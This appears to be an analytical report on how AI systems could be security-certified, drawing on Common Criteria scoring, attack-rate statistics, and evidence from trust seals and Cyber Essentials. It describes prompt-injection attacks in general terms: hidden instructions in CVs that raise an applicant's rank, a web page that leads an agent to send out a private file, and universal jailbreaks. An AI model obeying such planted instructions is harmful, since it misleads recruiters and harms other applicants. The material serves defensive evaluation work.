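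Under PWI 25543, WG 3 is collecting cases that do not fit the idea of a product installed on the customer's premises, including cloud services and AI. The group is considering whether to redefine the target of evaluation or widen the meaning of "IT product". Its conclusions would go into the next revision of the Common Criteria, which is probably years away because the latest edition of the method, ISO's *Requirements and methodology for IT security evaluation* (2026), came out only in May.

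Other groups have started practical work. The *Liaison Statement* (2026) from CCUF, the forum for Common Criteria users, lists a technical community for the cloud. The programme of the Rome conference, ICCC (2026), included talks on evaluating a database service instead of a database, and on experience with ISO 9569, a patch management method. A cloud customer needs at least to know when the model changes, so a scheme could require the model's owner to keep a named version available and announce its replacement.

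Evaluators could misapply one existing Common Criteria rule to AI systems. Under the rule, an attack does not count as exploitable if the opportunity for it is too short. For example, an attack that takes two weeks fails if the system changes its cryptographic key every week. Updating a model every week may not give the same protection, because a new version is often vulnerable to the attacks that worked on its predecessor, whereas a new key has nothing in common with the old one. Before accepting a company's argument that its weekly updates leave too little time for an attack, evaluators would have to test whether attacks on one version still work on the next.

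### From a success rate to a pass mark

An attack on a chip usually either extracts the key or fails. Many attacks on AI systems work only some of the time, so someone has to decide how often a product may fail. The acceptance criteria in clause 11.9 of prEN 18282 probably leave that decision to the provider.

The Common Criteria offer a way to convert a success rate into effort. Common Criteria's method lets evaluators calculate, from a first result, how many repeated attempts an attack is likely to take. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the attacker needs on average

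1 / p

attempts. At the 2 percent success rate in the example of the CV software, that is 50 attempts. An attacker who can make one attempt a minute needs less than an hour, which scores no points for time. An applicant who can submit only one CV a week needs almost a year, which scores 19. The same model could therefore fail in a public chatbot and pass in a recruitment system that limits applications, and this seems right, because the limit is a real obstacle to the attacker. The calculation assumes that one applicant has to make all the attempts, however. Fifty applicants who each try once would have a success between them in the first week, on average.

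Even with such a conversion, someone has to choose the level that each kind of product must reach. In the Common Criteria, a document called a protection profile does this by setting the security requirements for a type of product. Technical communities of makers, laboratories and government bodies write many of these profiles. In March 2026 CCUF listed nine communities, including ones for biometrics, databases and disk encryption. None was for AI, which appeared only as a candidate on the agenda of an April workshop.

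A French laboratory has proposed a modular protection profile for any machine learning system. According to ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), evaluators would use traditional penetration testing on the AI-specific assets defined in prEN 18282, rather than concentrate on exploiting the model. Laboratories could start fairly soon because they already have the skills. Such an evaluation should show whether an intruder can replace the checkout's model or tamper with its training data, but it might not show whether a customer can fool the checkout with a sticker, so a buyer would need other evidence for that.

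### Tests that another laboratory can repeat

Common Criteria's method requires evaluators to describe each penetration test in enough detail for a colleague to repeat it and get the same overall result, although minor things such as the date in a log file may differ. But language models often give different answers to the same input. ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026) calls this a challenge to the core of the development and testing requirements, which assume that a given input leads to a predictable output.

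Suppose two laboratories each test the CV software with 500 doctored CVs. One might count 10 successful attacks and the other 16 without either making a mistake. If the threshold is 3 percent, the software passes in the first laboratory and fails in the second. A larger test would make such disagreements rarer, and so would a rule that the upper confidence limit must stay below the threshold. A laboratory could also freeze a copy of the model and switch off the randomness in its answers, but then it would be testing the software under conditions its users may never see.

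The talk in Rome offered two remedies. The long-term one is to extend protection profiles with packages of requirements that define limits for probabilistic outputs. The other is available now, at EAL 2, the second-lowest of the seven standard assurance levels. The maker treats the language model as a component that performs no security function, and places it between ordinary, predictable "mediator" programs. For the CV software, the mediator could give the model one CV at a time and accept only a number from 0 to 100 in return. Evaluators could then test the mediator like any other software.

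This design is close to CaMeL's and has the same gap. The certificate could accurately state that a hidden instruction cannot make the software send an email, but not that an applicant's score is fair, because the evaluation does not cover the model that produces the score. Such a certificate would therefore be more useful for an assistant that handles bank transfers than for recruitment software.

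### Language models score too low for the table

ISO/IEC 25959 covers image recognition, though its scope allows others to use it elsewhere. Its editors seem to be looking beyond image recognition too. In March, WG 3 asked experts for more attack scenarios. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the summary of a talk by one of the editors, says the focus will be on imminent threats to deep learning models, including language models, and on AI agents. It also mentions possible new projects to try out the scores on a model product, which apparently has not been done yet.

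A greater obstacle is that the general table hardly distinguishes between weak and strong defences for language models. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one system and more than seven hours for a later one. Both attacks earn no points for time in the table because each took less than a day. If the experts used only public information, ordinary access and standard equipment, the later attack scores 6, all for expertise, which is well within the lowest band, Basic. Another 3 points for restricted information would bring the total to 9, which is still Basic.

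A language model with such a jailbreak would therefore fail at every level if its security target included a claim that it resisted jailbreaks, even if a better defence had added hours to the attack. A table for language models could include finer steps below one day, which would give companies some credit for better defences. But a model that passed on that scale would be much easier to attack than a chip that passed at the level of the same name, so the scheme would at least need different names for its levels to avoid confusion.

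Another open question is how to score multi-step attacks on agents. An attacker might plant an instruction in a web page, use the agent to read a private file, and then get it to send the file out. O'Donoghue reports that the smart card table does not really consider such attacks, even for ordinary software. His example is an attack on the protected area of a phone chip that exploited four separate flaws. Finding each flaw is worth only 6 to 8 points. Adding the scores would give 24 to 32 points, while counting only the hardest flaw would give 8, and the choice could decide whether the product passes.

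He also notes that the smart card table gives points for factors that matter little in a remote attack, such as how many chips the attacker destroys or how hard the package is to open. The group uses the table anyway because there are few established alternatives. GlobalPlatform's experts are developing a separate method for software, with levels that depend on the attacker's expertise and time. An AI table could include parts of this method, since attackers also reach most language models over a network.

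### Laboratories that know how to attack a model

The value of a certificate based on attacks depends on the skill of the people who carry them out. An evaluator with ten years' experience of chips may never have designed an adversarial sticker. ISO/IEC 19896-3 sets out the knowledge and skills that Common Criteria evaluators need, and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency was due to report in Rome on a competence framework for evaluators and certifiers. Both concern evaluators in general, so a scheme for AI would also need to test whether a laboratory can break a model, for instance by giving the laboratory a model with known weaknesses and counting how many it finds.

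Sharing knowledge between laboratories would also help. GlobalPlatform's group keeps a catalogue of attacks for makers and laboratories, admits at most two experts per member and requires them to sign a confidentiality agreement. This arrangement would only partly suit AI. Secrecy is valuable for an attack that few people could reinvent, but much research on attacking AI is already public.

Laboratories will also need powerful AI tools, because a weak automated attacker can make a model look more resistant than it is. But according to ICCC, such tools bring risks to data protection and reliability, and evaluators who rely on them may lose their skills. ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (2026) adds that evaluations have to be reproducible, which limits where a laboratory can use AI. A laboratory could record every successful attack its tool found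 and replay those attacks, even if the tool would not find the same ones again.

### When should a certificate end?

Under the EU scheme, the holder of a certificate is expected to reassess the product for each newly published vulnerability that may apply to it. If exploiting the flaw takes more effort than the certified level covers, the flaw counts as residual and the certificate stands. Otherwise the maker has to fix or mitigate it. Malacario and colleagues, who work for Italy's cybersecurity agency, propose speeding up the reassessment by estimating the attack potential automatically from each published flaw's existing severity score.

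Their method would do little for the checkout whose score fell from 20 to 11. The sticker attack would not appear in a list of new vulnerabilities, because it was already known and the evaluators had accepted it as residual. It became exploitable only because someone released a better tool. A rule for AI certificates would therefore need a second trigger. The scheme could require laboratories to rescore known residual attacks at fixed intervals, say every six months, and whenever a much stronger attack tool became available.

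The scheme would also need a rule for what happens after a lower score. Withdrawing the certificate at once would punish a maker who has done nothing wrong, and might leave shops with hundreds of uncertified checkouts, but new buyers would be misled if it stayed in force unchanged. A reasonable compromise would be to lower the certified level publicly, in this case from AVA_VAN.4 to AVA_VAN.2, and give the maker a fixed period to restore it. Customers whose contracts or regulators require the higher level would then know they have to add their own protection, such as an employee who checks the bottles.

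## Is a certificate useful if attacks can still succeed?

A certificate for an AI system can be useful even if some attacks still succeed, as long as buyers can see which attacks the assessors tried, how capable an attacker they assumed and how often the attacks worked. Older schemes show that a certificate's usefulness depends heavily on what the assessors check. Websites with a well-known trust seal were once more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, while British firms with a basic cybersecurity certificate make far fewer insurance claims than other firms.

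### Wait, or certify something now?

The case for waiting comes largely from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (the German BSI). In slides for an ENISA conference, the German BSI (2023) wrote that methods and tools for auditing AI "either do not exist yet or are not yet sufficiently applicable in practice".

The office had already agreed on a sequence of steps with the TÜV association and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) recommended first studying a few critical uses and collecting the methods that work there, then writing technical guidelines, and finally developing standards. It also said that no defence, or combination of defences, reliably stops adaptive attacks, which is still true.

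Waiting would leave companies, which are buying AI systems anyway, with little to go on except the sellers' claims. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, argues that providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards for judging their own systems. The law does not solve this problem either. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects.

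**Certifying the organisation.** Some parts of an AI system's development are much easier to audit than others. In a second paper with the same title, Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues (2022) scored seven aspects from 0 (not auditable) to 10 (fully auditable). Traceability and risk management scored highest, while security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most work. The scores were based on the experts' intuition, but they fit what certifiers have since chosen to sell.

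Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) give the main argument for certifying organisations in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for ENISA. They argue that AI is essentially software, so general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 can reduce many of its risks if companies get guidance on applying them. They add that these standards apply to the organisation, while the right security measures depend on the particular system.

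A British survey suggests how large that gap can be. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, included 53 organisations that held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, which covers five basic technical controls such as firewalls and prompt updates. Of these, 42 percent said they met only some of the five. The sample is small, and ISO/IEC 27001 lets organisations choose controls to suit their risks, but a buyer who assumed that certificate holders had all five controls in place would often have been wrong.

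A speaker at the second German workshop proposed that existing biometric certification schemes also test resistance to attacks on the model. As Berghoff and colleagues summarise the talk, a face-recognition system may rarely accept the wrong person and include protection against fakes, yet still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. The speaker wanted schemes such as FIDO's and the Common Criteria to test for vulnerability to adversarial examples and model theft, and for reliance on irrelevant features such as the background of a photograph. This is a practical place to start because the laboratories and pass marks already exist.

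**Certifiers could require designs that limit the damage.** The EU's Joint Research Centre argues in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* that the Act's cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole AI system, of which the model is only one part. On this reading, a provider could make up for a weak model with protections around it. The German experts similarly suggested in 2021 that developers restrict the model's task or combine it with conventional software. A certifier who applied this idea strictly would refuse to certify an agent with unlimited access to a bank account, however rarely attackers fooled its model.

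**Some uses may be too risky for AI.** Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues accept that a risk analysis may lead to a complete ban on AI for a particular use. For less clear cases, they suggest asking whether the AI at least does better than the people or conventional technology it would replace, including under attack. An airport could compare a face-recognition gate with a guard, for example. The comparison should include how easily an attack can be repeated. A pattern that defeats one gate may work at every airport with the same model, so it could be easier to repeat than getting a lookalike past one guard after another.

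A scheme could combine several of these positions by excluding the most dangerous uses, checking the limits on damage, and then measuring resistance to attack. The German BSI is no longer waiting. According to usd, its 2026 draft framework, A5, starts with a baseline module for all technologies and applications, and an audit method that follows the international auditing standard ISAE 3000. A baseline that general can hardly set an acceptable attack success rate for each use, so that harder task probably remains.

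### Trust seals on untrustworthy websites

The best evidence that a certificate can mislead comes from website seals. TRUSTe, an American company, sold a seal that websites displayed to show that they handled personal data properly. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared sites that held the seal in January 2006 with other popular sites, about 529,000 in all.

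To judge the sites, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software gave each site's registration form a different email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and checked for spyware. He also looked at a stricter privacy seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau.

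| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if good sites are more likely than bad ones to have it:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

For TRUSTe, the figures were 0.17 percent and 0.38 percent, so the seal was a reason to trust a site slightly less. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with registration forms or downloads. BBBOnLine's seal was associated with more trustworthy sites, but with only three bad sites the difference was not statistically significant.

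Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which is a reason for some caution. TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion and replied that 12 percent of applicants failed and every successful applicant had to change something first. They could both be right, because TRUSTe's rules did not limit the number of messages a site could send. A site could correct its privacy policy to get the seal and still send its users excessive email. A tester who gave one certified site an email address received 485 messages per week.

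TRUSTe also had little reason to be strict, because the sites it certified paid it up to $7,999 a year. It relied largely on their self-assessments and had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and none led it to require a change from a member.

The closest AI equivalent would be a cheap seal that a company gets by describing its own practices. Companies with weak products would gain the most from it, and buyers could easily mistake it for evidence that a product resists attack. A scheme whose testers attack the product should attract fewer such companies, because they would risk paying for a test and failing it. Edelman's percentages do not apply to AI products, since he measured junk mail and unwanted software on consumer websites.

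Strict assessment can limit how many applicants a scheme certifies. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail, had a backlog, and reported only 631 certificates before it closed the programme to new applicants. An AI scheme that needs skilled attackers for every assessment could have the same problem.

### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme offers more encouraging evidence. Since 2014 it has certified organisations that have five controls in place: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malicious software, and security updates. At the basic level, a certification body reviews the organisation's self-assessment. For Cyber Essentials Plus, assessors also test the organisation's computers.

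Smaller organisations get free insurance with the certificate, which makes it possible to compare claims:

| Publication | Claims by certified organisations compared with others |
|---|---|
| NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) | Small and medium-sized firms 60% less likely to need to claim |
| NCSC's 2023 review, quoted by DSIT | 80% fewer claims, in data from 2022 |
| Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024) | 92% less likely to claim |

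The 80 percent figure comes from a reasonable comparison, between certified and uncertified holders of the same policy. But DSIT does not give the number of organisations or claims behind it, and Anne W, an NCSC official, does not give them for the 92 percent figure. Readers cannot tell whether the scheme became more effective between these publications or the figures simply vary. The free insurance is also limited to organisations with a turnover under £20 million, so claims on it are weak evidence about large companies.

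A bigger problem is that careful firms may be more likely to get certified. *The Record's Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1 percent of eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024. Suppose careful firms make 2 claims per 1,000 firms each year and careless ones make 12, with or without a certificate. If all certified firms are careful but only one in five uncertified firms is, the uncertified firms average 10 claims per 1,000. Certified firms would then make 80 percent fewer claims, even though the certificate didn't prevent any.

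Self-selection probably doesn't explain everything. In DSIT's survey of 606 current and former certificate holders, 35 percent said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. DSIT also cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, in which the controls mitigated 99 percent of vulnerabilities exposed to the internet. St James's Place, a financial company that requires Cyber Essentials Plus throughout its network, reports about 80 percent fewer security incidents, according to IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. IASME runs the scheme, and other changes at the company could have contributed, but self-selection is a less likely explanation when the whole network has to be certified.

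A certificate that only identifies already careful firms is still useful to an insurer or a buyer. But a government that wants to reduce attacks needs to know whether certification changes what firms do.

The results carry over only partly to AI. Cyber Essentials targets common attacks that have reliable defences, and its basic controls have stayed the same for a decade. Nobody has a comparable set of controls for prompt injection, so it would be unreasonable to expect an AI certificate to cut successful attacks by 80 or 90 percent. The evidence applies best to the conventional parts of an AI system, such as who can replace the model and what the model is allowed to do. An AI scheme could also produce better evidence than the British scheme by publishing the number of insured systems and claims from the start.

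### False confidence and preparing for the test

Critics of early certification worry that it will make people too confident. Among Cyber Essentials users, 91 percent said the scheme had made them more confident that they were protected. But DSIT surveyed 516 organisations that had never held the certificate and found similarly high confidence in their own security, which it suspects is overconfidence. Some certified organisations said the process had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about, so refusing to certify anything would not necessarily make people more cautious.

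Buyers are more likely to be overconfident than the assessed company, because they usually see only the certificate. According to Edelman, a property website that displayed TRUSTe's seal reported more registrations. Its visitors may well have assumed that the seal covered more than a privacy policy.

Companies will also prepare for the test, which is good if the preparation makes the system safer. Cafcass, a public body that advises family courts, now installs security updates within 14 days, which protects it whether or not it is being assessed. Preparing for a fixed list of prompt injections is less useful, since defences that resist old attacks often fail against attacks adapted to get around them. Testers therefore need to write new attacks for each assessment, although this makes the test more expensive and harder to repeat.

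Another objection is that certification locks in outdated methods. Bezombes and colleagues expected early robustness standards to need regular updates as research advanced, and noted a lack of standards for assessors' skills and tools. The objection is a strong argument against listing attacks in an international standard that takes four years to write, but a weaker one against certification, because a scheme can keep its general rules in a standard and its attacks in a separate document that experts revise every few months. Cyber Essentials reviews its controls every 12 months, and its certificates last only one year.

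Supporters of early certification can argue that it saves buyers time by making suppliers easier to compare. DSIT's respondents estimated they spent an average of 264 minutes checking the security of an uncertified supplier. They saved 58 minutes if the supplier had Cyber Essentials and 84 if it had Cyber Essentials Plus, which suggests they trust outside testing more. These are rough estimates, and some suppliers said customers still sent them the full questionnaire. An AI certificate would probably save buyers little time unless it included results for the attacks they care about.

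Certification can also lead companies to find and repair faults. When TÜV Austria applied its AI audit catalogue to an app that looks for skin cancer, it found problems with privacy and biased data, according to Berghoff and colleagues. The same process could also expose security flaws. TRUSTe's handling of complaints shows that the pressure to repair faults can disappear after the certificate is issued. An AI scheme would therefore need deadlines for repairs and a duty to publish successful attacks.

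### A certificate for the CV software

Suppose the CV-ranking company hires a laboratory to attack its software. A useful certificate might read:

> This certificate covers CV Ranker 4.2 with language model 7.0 and input filter 3.1. In October 2026, four testers who knew how the filter worked spent 20 working days looking for hidden instructions that would raise an applicant's rank, using the AI attack tool named in the annex. They then submitted 1,000 CVs with their best wordings, and 8 rose by ten places or more. Hidden instructions in one CV could not change another applicant's score or send a message. The assessors confirmed this by replacing the language model with a program that obeyed every instruction. They did not test for poisoned training data or attacks by the company's staff. The certificate expires on 31 October 2027, and the laboratory will repeat the test with current tools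 in April. The company may repair the filter if it reruns the recorded attacks and publishes the results. A new language model requires a new test.

A recruiter could use this information to estimate how many attacks will succeed. If 10,000 people apply in a year and 1 in 20 hides an instruction in their CV, there will be 500 attempts. At the laboratory's success rate of 0.8 percent, about four would work. The real number could be lower, because most applicants are less skilled than the testers, or much higher if somebody posts a successful wording online. The recruiter might then decide to have a person read every CV near the top of the ranking.

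The company's marketing department would probably prefer something shorter:

| Wording | Is it true and useful? |
|---|---|
| "Certified secure against prompt injection" | False, because eight attacks worked. |
| "99.2 percent secure" | Misleading, because an applicant can reuse a wording that works. |
| "Independently tested with 1,000 attacks" | True, but it leaves out the result. |
| "Made by an ISO/IEC 42001-certified company" | True if the company holds that certificate, but not evidence that the software resists attack. |
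| "One applicant's hidden instructions cannot change another applicant's score" | True and useful for the certified version. |

The last claim does not cover the dishonest applicant's own score, which is why the certificate also needs the result of 8 in 1,000.
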